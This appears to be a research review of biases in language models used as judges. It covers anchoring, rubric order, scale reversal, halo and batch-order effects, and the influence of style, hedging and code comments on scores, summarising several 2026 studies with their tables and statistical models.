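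Llama 3.3 graded student texts too harshly when five reference texts were ordered from best to worst, and too leniently when they were ordered from worst to best. In both cases, its grades shifted toward the grades of the reference texts that came last. Both orders show the model the same range of grades, so what it learns from them about the scale's strictness cannot explain why the error changed direction.

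Kubesch and colleagues also tried the mixed orders 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 and 1, 5, 3, which did worse on good and bad student texts. Both orders end on a text graded 3. A pull towards the last grade would produce this result, because it would move the grades of very good and very bad texts towards the middle.

Kubesch and colleagues found the order from best to worst the most stable and used it for the full set of exams. Agreement on the final grade was 0.40 with three reference texts (graded 1, 3 and 5), 0.25 with five and 0.29 with none. It rose to 0.43 when the judge saw three texts for the longer first task and five for the shorter second one. The evidence for the order effect is thin. They compared the orders in preliminary trials and don't report the size of the shifts. Most of their results come from a single run, and each exam had only one human grader. Their study also can't separate the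 effect of the last grade from the effect of the last text, because each text kept its own grade in every order.

### Calibration examples with a newer judge

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a much newer model than the Llama judges, on RewardBench 2. This test set has 1,753 questions with four answers each, one of them correct. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. A question counted as right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie for first place counted as wrong.

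To make each calibration example, the researchers picked another question at random, had GPT-5.4 score one of its answers, and put that answer and score into the prompt. The prompt included a correct answer ("high"), an incorrect one ("low"), one of each, or an answer from a different category, such as mathematics when the question being graded was about safety. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the correct answer, with one score per answer and with the average of eight scores.

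| Example in the prompt | One score | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One high and one low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

When GPT-5.4 gave one score, every kind of example beat the baseline by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The baseline's 95% interval is ±2.1 points, so these gains may be due to chance. They disappeared when the model gave eight scores. An example from another category did as well as a high-scoring one from the same category, which suggests that any benefit did not depend on the example's subject.

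These figures are almost no help in telling whether the example's score pulled the new scores toward it. All four answers to a question got the same calibration example, so if it had lowered each score by a point, the same answer would still have won and accuracy would not have changed. A very strong pull would have squeezed the four scores together, causing more ties and lowering accuracy. The table shows no clear drop in accuracy, so a very strong pull is unlikely. To detect a moderate pull, Lail and Markham would have to compare the average scores given with high-scored and low-scored examples.

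A shift of the whole scale changes who passes at a school with a fixed pass mark. It is less of a concern for a team that uses a judge to pick the best of several answers, as long as the judge gets the same example with every answer.

### The position of each score description

A rubric is a list of options, and language models often favour options in certain places in a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects scoring, using six open models and four datasets of chat answers, stories and news summaries.

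To separate the effect of a description's position from that of its score level, Xu and colleagues scored every answer under ten orders of the rubric's descriptions. In an ordinary rubric, the last description is usually also the highest score, so a judge may pick it often because the answers deserve it. Five of the orders run upwards, each starting at a different level and wrapping around at the end (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the other five run downwards. Each level therefore appears twice in each position, and a judge that goes only by the levels should choose each position 20% of the time, however generous or harsh it is.

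The table gives the results for the news summaries. Its last column shows how strongly position affected each judge over all four datasets.

| Judge | Chose the first-listed level | Chose the last-listed level | Spread of the position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
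| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |

On all four datasets, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the top of the list and Gemma-3-27B favoured the bottom, so no single order suits every judge.

The figures in the last column come from a model of the judge's choice:

u = γ + β + α

Here u is the attractiveness of a level in a given position. Its three parts are γ, how well the level fits the answer; β, the judge's general preference for that level; and α, the effect of the position. The table shows the standard deviation of α over the five positions. For Gemma-3-27B, moving a level from an average position to one that is a standard deviation more favourable roughly doubles its odds, since e^0.72 is about 2.1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same move raises the odds by about 16%.

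A level's position in the list affected scores in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but in most cases the effect was small. Even Gemma-3-27B chose the last-listed level less than a third of the time, so a level's description mattered more than its position.

Even a small position effect can change which answer ranks first. On the three datasets with four competing answers per question, Xu and colleagues compared the average score over the ten orders with the average of ten runs in the usual order. The top-ranked answer differed for 15% to 41% of questions. Some of these differences probably come from ties, because ten runs in one order at temperature 0 almost always give the same whole number, while averaging over ten orders gives fractional scores that separate tied answers. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall preference for any position, but its top-ranked answer still differed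 for 21% to 38% of questions.

Changing the number of score levels did not eliminate the position effect. Five of the six judges had their smallest effect on a scale of three or five levels. Gemma-3-27B's effect was nearly twice as large with nine levels as with five, although the nine-level test covered only two of the datasets.

Instructions also did little to reduce the effect. Telling the judge to ignore the order left it at 0.99 times its original size, and asking for a step-by-step check lowered it to 0.92 times. Writing the levels as running prose instead of a list increased it to 1.21 times. The best prompt Xu and colleagues tried included two worked examples with scores, one at each end of the scale, which reduced the effect to 0.66 times. These examples apparently made the judge rely less on the rubric's layout. If they also pulled scores towards their own values, that pull would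 be part of β and would not appear in the 0.66 figure.

### Reversing the scale

Some judges give the same score repeatedly. Mixtral 8x7B, which Kubesch and colleagues tried before choosing Llama, gave almost every exam a 3. GPT-4o tended to give 4s in Li and colleagues' experiments. A judge that gives many 4s might favor the digit itself, or it might apply the rubric leniently, so that most answers fit the description of a good one. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it moved each description together with its number.

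Kim and colleagues reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, to separate the effect of the score descriptions from a bias toward particular digits. They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back to the ordinary scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, an answer that gets a 4 on the ordinary scale should get a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If the judge is biased toward the digit 4, it gives a 4 on both scales, and the reversed score converts to 2.

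Because a judge may disagree with itself even on an unchanged prompt, the researchers also ran the ordinary scale twice. Their measure is

Δ = (share of equal scores in two ordinary runs) − (share of equal scores in an ordinary and a reversed run).

The table shows the result for six of their seven judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Judge | Same score, ordinary scale twice | Same score after reversal | Δ, percentage points |
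|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 both kept about four fifths of their scores after the reversal, but the first column shows that the reversal affected Gemma-4-31B more. Gemma-4-31B almost never changed a score on a plain rerun, so the reversal caused nearly all of its changes. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was ordinary variation.

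Δ was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and above two percentage points in 30. Larger models were not always better, as Qwen3.5-122B had a larger Δ than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks. GPT-5.4's Δ ranged from zero on JudgeBench, where each question has a verifiably correct answer, to 15.5 points on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. Exact agreement is harder to reach with ten levels than with five, so these two figures are not directly comparable.

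The numbers on the scale therefore affect scores, although on nearly every benchmark most scores remained equivalent after the scale was reversed. The reason for the effect is less clear. A judge might revert to treating 5 as the best score, favour a particular digit, or draw the line between neighbouring levels in a slightly different place. Exact agreement does not distinguish between these possibilities. Kim and colleagues cite other work that examines the question more directly by having models generate random numbers and recording which ones they produce most often.

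Kim and colleagues averaged two ordinary scores, two reversed scores (where 1 is best), or one of each, and compared the averages with human ratings or the benchmark's correct choices. Their figures imply that the four open judges' reversed scores were about as accurate as their ordinary ones in most cases, so the unfamiliar scale doesn't seem to have simply confused them. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the test that Lail and Markham used, the reversed scores were more accurate by about 2.7 points for Gemma-4-31B and 2.2 for GPT-OSS-120B.

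Averaging one score from each direction did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. The two directions therefore do not seem to produce equal and opposite errors, which would have cancelled in the average.

As with the rubric changes of Li and colleagues, the reversal changed individual scores much more than overall accuracy. It could still change how a judge ranked systems. GPT-4o mini's rankings on BiGGen Bench in the two directions had a correlation of only 0.286, where 1 means the same order. Five of the seven judges, including GPT-5.4, ranked the systems identically in both directions.

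The effect also depended on what the judge was scoring. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest Δ for consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest for coherence or relevance, which call for an overall impression. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies more on the numbers when it has nothing outside the answer to check against. This explanation fits only part of the data. GPT-5.4, the seventh judge, had its largest Δ, 8.7 points, for consistency, and on BiGGen Bench, safety was the second most affected ability even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

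## Studies of scores given together in one prompt

A judge's own earlier scores can also act as anchors. When a rubric has several criteria, asking for all the scores in one reply is cheaper than sending the answer once per criterion. Operators often score many answers in one prompt for the same reason. In both cases the judge writes the scores one after another, and each later score depends on text that includes the earlier ones.

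Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, write this out for a prompt with k texts, x, and k verdicts, y:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_k₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one verdict given everything to the right of the bar.

The formula allows earlier scores to influence later ones in either direction. In assimilation, later scores move towards earlier ones, so a low score for coherence lowers the score for accuracy. In a contrast effect, later scores move away from earlier ones, so a decent essay scores lower after a brilliant one than after a poor one. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier score pulls later ones towards it, which would be assimilation.

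### Several criteria for one answer

An early test, reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), used two OpenAI models from 2023. GPT-4 rated the SummEval news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of .979, compared with .315 for human experts.

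A well-organised summary can get its facts wrong, so if GPT-4 had assessed coherence and consistency separately, the two scores would have correlated well below .979. The coherence score did not necessarily influence the consistency score, because GPT-4 might have formed one impression of the summary and based both scores on it even in separate replies. The comparison with the human experts also exaggerates the gap, because they rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

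Stureborg and colleagues then changed the order of the criteria, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of summaries. For coherence, τ was 0.400 when the model scored it first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. They attribute the decline to anchoring on the scores already given. Assimilation would lower agreement in this way, but so would contrast or scoring that gets noisier as the reply gets longer. The decline is also small, and τ rose slightly between third and last place.

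### Why correlated criterion scores do not prove bias

In the halo effect, a grader's overall impression of an answer influences the scores for separate criteria. High correlations between criteria can be a sign of this, but they also occur without bias, because good answers are often good in several respects. For example, a student who has written many essays will probably have better grammar and a better-organised argument than one who has written few.

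In Sunkavalli's audit, each judge scored Portuguese practice essays on five competencies in a single reply. The average correlation between competency scores ranged from .48 to .79 across judges and was .64 for the human marks. An unbiased judge's scores would also correlate well above zero on these essays, but nobody knows exactly how far above.

Sunkavalli therefore took out the shared quality of each essay before measuring halo. The audit was pre-registered, which means that its hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection began. The calculation has three steps:

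1. Fit a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners, to all the scores. It gives the odds that an essay gets score level k and not the level below:

   log(P_k / P_k₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ a small adjustment for the repeat run, and τ_k the difficulty of that step on the scale.

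2. Subtract the score that the model predicts from the score that the judge gave, and divide by the spread that the model expects. The result is a standardised residual.

3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of competencies, and average the ten correlations.

Suppose the scores as a whole put an essay in the middle of the range, but one judge rates it highly on all five competencies. That judge's five residuals for the essay are all positive. If the judge often departs from the prediction in the same direction on all five, its residuals correlate and its halo value is high, whereas the value is near zero if its departures on grammar are unrelated to its departures on argument.

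The twelve judges had a mean residual halo of .264, with individual values from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The planned comparison was with trained people who had graded two sets of English essays. Their residual halo was between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, which gave a pooled baseline of .148. The judges' mean exceeded this baseline by .116, which met the registered threshold of more than .10.

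This comparison was weak, because the people and the judges had scored different essays, in different languages and on different rubrics. After seeing the result, Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everybody's scores for each set. The result reversed:

| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
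|---|---|---|---|
| First set | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Second set | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge had more halo than the higher of the two human raters on either set.

The human raters' values depend on whose scores the statistical model includes, so they don't show that people are worse. The values were .00 to .26 when the model covered only the human raters' own scores, and rose to between .36 and .59 when it also covered the judges'. This is probably because eleven language models outnumber two people, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the language models' consensus. A person who disagrees with that consensus about an essay will differ from it on every trait, and the calculation counts this as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open until someone runs a registered comparison on the same essays, and acknowledges that the extra check might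 not have happened if the first result had gone the other way.

The audit did not vary the order of the competencies, so it can't show whether earlier scores influenced later ones. But part of the halo effect seems to come from scoring the competencies together, since the effect shrank for five of the six judges that Sunkavalli retested with a separate call for each competency.

### Many answers in one batch

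When a prompt contains different answers, an experimenter can avoid the problem of shared quality by shuffling the answers into random batches. The other answers in a random batch carry no information about how good a particular answer is, so if that answer's verdict changes with the batch, the cause is either the batch or ordinary noise.

Xie and Alanwar tested this with five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the models rated the harm of social-media comments on five levels, and a comment counted as flagged if it was rated at the level for insults and harassment or higher. In another, they compared short answers to science questions with a reference answer and graded them incorrect, partially correct or correct. In a third, they guessed a customer's star rating from the text of the review. Each task had 2,000 items, which the researchers randomly divided into prompts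 of 25 three times.

The table gives the share of decisions (flagged or not, correct or not) that differed between two of these random divisions. The baseline is the largest change from a trivial alteration: renaming the item labels, rewording the instruction, or running the same prompts one at a time.

| Judge | Harm, new batches | Harm, baseline | Grading, new batches | Grading, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
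| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |

One student wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies in its range of tolerance, which matches the reference answer. Qwen3-4B graded this answer as correct when it was alone in the prompt and in one random batch, but as partially correct in two other random batches. The instructions in the prompt were to grade each answer on its own.

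Larger models did somewhat better. With four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 5.9% to 14.6% of decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points above the baseline. The star ratings were much more stable. New batches changed the star rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but only 2.9% to 3.9% crossed the line between three and four stars. Most reviews make the customer's opinion obvious, so few are near that line.

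An accuracy check would hardly have noticed any of this. Xie and Alanwar measured ranking accuracy by AUROC, the chance that an item with a positive human label scores above one with a negative label. Compared with grading one item at a time, batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010 for the five smaller models. They also give the reason. If e_A and e_B are the shares of wrong decisions in two conditions, and e_AB is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

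flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

Suppose a judge grades the same items in two different batchings and gets 25% of decisions wrong each time, but only 19% of items are wrong in both. Its accuracy is the same, but 12% of its decisions have changed. This may not matter for a platform's statistics, but it matters to a student whose answer was graded correct in one batch and only partially correct in another.

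### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes three things for an answer: which 24 others are in the prompt (membership), their order, and the answer's place in the list (its slot). Xie and Alanwar built batches that changed only some of these to separate their effects. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the harm task. The percentages are averages over the three divisions, so the last row differs slightly from the figure above.

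| Change to the batch | Order | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the others, keep the slot | new | same | same | 9.3% |
| Shuffle the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.8% |
| New neighbours, keep the slot | new | same | new | 13.0% |
| New random batch | new | new | new | 14.9% |

The last row differs from the second only in membership, so membership adds 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points. By the same reasoning, the slot adds 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the neighbours, plus a small part from particular combinations of slot and neighbours. Subtraction works because half the probability of a flip equals the variance that the reshuffled factors cause in the decision, and the variances of independent factors add.

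Order had the largest share for every judge on both tasks, at 62% to 80% of all flips. Membership accounted for 14% at most.

The 9.3% in the first row understates the effect of order because it comes from five chosen slots, including the first, which is unusually stable. Across all five judges, shuffling the other items changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and 9.9% to 11.8% in the other four. When a judge reaches the first item, it has read all 25 texts but hasn't yet written a verdict. This suggests that its earlier verdicts cause much of the instability further down the list.

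Xie and Alanwar tested that directly by stopping a reply just before the verdict on a chosen item, replacing the earlier verdicts with those from a batch where the item had different neighbours, and reading the probabilities for the next digit. This changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbours' texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, usually less than either alone, perhaps because verdicts that don't match the texts are themselves disruptive. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level changed between 8% and 54% of decisions, depending on the judge and task.

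### Why voting leaves so many flips

One partial remedy is to grade each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each answer. Xie and Alanwar graded every batch in two of their random divisions in nine orders, which took nine times as many model calls. The majority verdicts differed between the two divisions 52% to 60% as often as single verdicts had. With three orders, they differed 71% to 76% as often.

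The explanation starts with how flips relate to variance. Imagine that the judge has a hidden score for each answer and decides by whether it passes a threshold. If the batch contributes a small share D of the variance in the hidden scores, and the threshold is at the median, the flip rate is roughly

√(2D) / π.

When the disturbance makes up 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions flip, and at 10%, about 14% flip. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of this share, so even small disturbances flip many decisions, and reducing the disturbance lowers the flip rate slowly. For example, averaging nine hidden scores cuts the variance of the disturbance to a ninth, but the flips only to about a third.

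A majority vote is less effective than that average because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold. According to Xie and Alanwar's model, nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips even if batch membership had no effect. Membership accounts for the difference between that and the 52–60% that remain. Reordering a batch doesn't change which answers are in it, so no number of reorderings can average out their influence.

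Voting over different random batches averages it out, but the result can still differ from the judge's decision about an answer graded alone. The majority vote over fifteen random batches differed from the single-item decision for 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. Some of this difference is a general shift in the judge's decisions. For example, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments seen one at a time and 31% in batches. Where the two decisions disagreed, the fifteen-batch majority matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did in four of the ten combinations of judge and task, so batching did not always make the decisions worse.

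### A model of a judge working through a list

Flip rates don't show the direction of a change, so they can't distinguish assimilation from contrast. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) measured the direction with three commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Every prompt contained all 30, and the model accepted or rejected them one by one.

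Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. This looks like a contrast effect, though the study's design alone could produce up to about 3.4 points of the 6.4-point gap. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a good one is accepted, the others are slightly weaker on average.

A statistical model can separate this from a real influence, because it estimates the quality of every proposal. Li and Ding model the log-odds that the judge accepts proposal v in position j of batch t:

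log-odds = θ_v + β₁Y_j₋₁ + β₂Y_j₋₂ + β₃Y_j₋₃ + γ[j = 1] + u_t

- θ_v is the quality of the proposal, as this judge sees it.
- Y_j₋₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not, and β₁ is the influence of that rating. A negative β₁ means contrast and a positive one assimilation. β₂ and β₃ do the same for the ratings two and three places back.
- γ applies only to the first proposal in the list. No rating comes before it, so the formula treats it like a proposal that follows rejections, and γ is the difference from that.
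- u_t is the stringency of the batch. It shifts all 30 ratings up or down together and varies randomly from batch to batch, with variance σ².

β₁ was negative for all three judges, so all three showed contrast. It was −0.53 for Gemini, which means that an acceptance multiplies the odds for the next proposal by about 0.59. A proposal with a 70% chance after a rejection would have a 58% chance after an acceptance. For Claude, β₁ was −1.06, and the same proposal would drop from 70% to 45%. Claude also had negative effects from two and three places back (−0.38 and −0.31). GPT-5.4-mini had a further effect from three places back, and Gemini had none beyond the previous rating.

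The first-position effect was negative for Gemini (−0.53) and positive for Claude (+1.88). Gemini's was about the same as its effect of a preceding acceptance, so a proposal's place in the list made little difference on average. Under the fitted model, Claude has a 91% chance of accepting the first of six equally good proposals, a 42% chance of accepting the second, and a 51% to 54% chance of accepting each of the rest. The evidence for a first-position effect in GPT-5.4-mini was borderline.

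The variance of batch stringency was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.42 for Claude and 1.17 for GPT-5.4-mini. A batch one standard deviation more lenient than average roughly doubles the odds of acceptance with Gemini and Claude and triples them with GPT-5.4-mini. Batch stringency makes ratings in the same batch resemble each other, so leaving it out of the analysis could make a lenient batch look like assimilation or hide some of the contrast.

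Li and Ding checked the statistical model on 100 new batches. They used it to simulate sequences of ratings and predict patterns such as how often an acceptance follows a rejection. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals. They present the model as a good summary of the ratings, not as an account of what happens inside the language model.

The contrast could have more than one cause. Xie and Alanwar cite findings that people rate items relative to the range they have seen and avoid long streaks of the same decision. A judge that compares proposals should react to the quality of the previous one, while a judge that avoids streaks should react only to the verdict it gave. The model includes that verdict but not the previous proposal's quality. In an experiment they cite that comes closer to testing comparison, researchers placed relevant or irrelevant documents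 before fixed target documents and again found contrast.

These results are compatible with the near-identical criterion scores that Stureborg and colleagues found. A low coherence score suggests that the same summary may have other faults, but a rejected proposal is not evidence that the next one is bad, and may make it look better. The evidence for contrast between items is stronger than the evidence for assimilation between criteria, because random ordering rules out most other explanations. However, the contrast evidence covers only accept-or-reject decisions, and scores on a five- or ten-point rubric may behave differently.

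Shuffling the list many times and averaging the ratings is enough to find the best proposal, provided that the top two are not too close. Averaging is less reliable for comparing groups, because acceptance rates level off near 0% and 100%. Two groups with the same average quality on the log-odds scale can therefore have different average acceptance rates if one group is more varied. In a simulation of this case by Li and Ding, the plain average favoured the more varied group in 83% of runs with 30 batches, rising to 98% with 150. This is an error if the aim is to compare quality, but the plain average is suitable for finding which group gets more acceptances.

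## Experiments that change an answer's style and keep its content

Style experiments change the answer and keep the rest of the prompt fixed, the reverse of the anchoring experiments. Researchers write a second version of an answer with different formatting, tone or grammar, then give the judge both versions with the same prompt. Subject, difficulty and argument should be the same across this matched pair, so their effects cancel out when the researchers subtract one score from the other.

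The rewriting is the weak point of these experiments, because a change of style can also change what a text claims or how easy it is to follow. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite research papers in a more confident and a more cautious style, and they illustrate the method on their own introduction. In the confident version, their framework alters a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". In the cautious version, it does so "while seeking to preserve" that content, which is a weaker claim. A reviewer who scores the cautious version lower may be reacting to the weaker claim rather than to the style.

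Automatic checks don't establish whether the rewrites kept the original content. The cautious rewrites scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the originals, but the score would be close to 1 in any case because 57% to 80% of sentences, depending on the style, were left unchanged. AlignScore, which estimates whether two texts agree on the facts, gave the cautious rewrites 0.895. The score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the words that express doubt or certainty, so those words alone had counted as a small change in content.

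### Slang, grammar mistakes and non-native phrasing

Jadhav and colleagues wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three times, once with spelling and grammar mistakes, once in slang, and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8"). Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the 60 originals and the 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average, with Cohen's d in brackets.

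| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

Mathematics and programming scores barely moved. Llama's average changes under the six conditions in those subjects add up to 0.40 points, compared with 3.85 for its three essay conditions. The only clear result outside essays was that Qwen scored mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. With 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one such result would be expected by chance.

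The d of 4.25 is so high largely because the essays lost similar numbers of points. Jadhav and colleagues seem to divide the mean loss by the standard deviation of the individual losses, which would be only 0.447 points (1.90 / 0.447 = 4.25). Since the scores are whole numbers and there were 20 essays, only two patterns fit. Either 19 essays lost exactly two points and one lost none, or 16 lost two, three lost one and one lost three. Similarly, non-native phrasing lowered the scores Qwen gave by less than informal language did, but it has the higher d because 18 essays lost exactly one point and two lost none.

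A penalty this uniform looks like a fixed deduction for slang, because if slang had damaged the arguments, it would presumably have damaged some more than others. This is suggestive at most, since whole-number scores hide small differences.

Informality can also be a real fault in an essay. A casual rewrite might turn "most studies find" into "everybody knows", which is a different and weaker claim. Ordinary essay rubrics often give marks for style. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a Korean writing rubric that assigns 50 of its 100 points to expression, including 5 for a register that suits the genre. A judge that has learned from such grading might keep applying it, even though Jadhav and colleagues instructed it not to penalise informal language. That would still be a bias under their rubric, but it would come from a standard that many teachers share. Their human scores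 are for each question, not each version, so we can't tell from them whether people would have graded the formal and informal essays alike.

The small effect in mathematics also has two possible explanations. The judges may have checked the steps, since a judge can verify that 2x = 8 gives x = 4 in any wording. Or the effect may be small because both judges gave near-perfect scores to most of the mathematics answers, and their scores had almost no correlation with the human ones. Judges that give nearly everything a 10 will show little style bias, whether or not they check the steps.

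Every original answer was also good, with a human score between 7 and 10, so the experiment could detect good answers losing points for poor style but not bad answers gaining points for good style.

### Superficial changes to working and faulty programs

Code makes better matched pairs than prose, because changing a comment or a variable's name doesn't change what the program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used this to test eight judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of five programming languages, they collected 200 beginners' contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by humans. The judges saw one program at a time and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it solved the problem, rather than a graded score.

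The researchers made six changes to the code. Three added a comment that called the code correct, attributed it to an expert, or attributed it to a beginner. A fourth added a few comments that misdescribed what the code did. The fifth replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and the sixth inserted a function that the program never used. The table shows how each change affected the share of Python programs that the judge called correct, in percentage points.

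| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment: correct code | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Comment: expert author | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Comment: beginner author | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
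| Random variable names | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Unused function | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

Each figure is based on 200 programs, so one program changes it by half a percentage point, and changes of two or three points mean little. Larger changes usually go in the same direction for correct and wrong programs, as the judge becomes more lenient or more severe towards both. Overall accuracy can hide this shift because when a judge accepts more programs of both kinds, its gains on correct programs offset its losses on wrong ones.

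Comments had the largest effects. The comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama-3.1-70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%, and the share of wrong ones from 16.5% to 41.9%. Misleading descriptions changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 points across all judges and languages, nearly always by making the judge reject more programs. These comments are claims about the program, though, and are more like the chatbot filenames in Popov's experiments than like slang or layout.

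The two changes that affect only how the code looks had smaller effects, averaging 4.3 points for random names and 3.1 for an unused function. Random names made judges more lenient in 80% of cases, although they make a program harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names look sophisticated to the judge. When they varied the length of the names with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, single-letter names made it more severe, while names of two or more letters made it increasingly lenient as they got longer.

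Adding one unused function did not shift judgments in a consistent direction, but adding several did. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 36.5% of the wrong Python programs correct in their original form, 43.2% with one unused function and 53.4% with eight. The programs with eight were about five times as long as the originals, and faults are harder to find in longer programs, so the rise may be due as much to missed faults as to the programs seeming more sophisticated.

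These results don't contradict the stable programming scores of Jadhav and colleagues, because much of the change in the table is in the verdicts on wrong programs, and their test included no wrong programs.

### Hedged and confident wording

Most of the evidence on tone concerns hedges, expressions such as "perhaps" and "it seems" that soften a claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested hedging with more recent judges than the other style experiments used. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Each judge separately reviewed a confident and a hedged version of every paper and rated each overall from 1 to 10, with anything above 4.5 counting as acceptance.

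| Judge | Mean rating, confident / hedged | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.5 | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2 / 6.7 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
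| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.0 / 7.7 | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six judges rated the confident versions higher on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean rating was only 0.4 points lower for the hedged versions, but its ratings clustered around the acceptance threshold, so about a fifth of the papers went from acceptance to rejection. Gemma 3's mean fell slightly more, but almost none of its decisions changed because it accepted nearly every paper.

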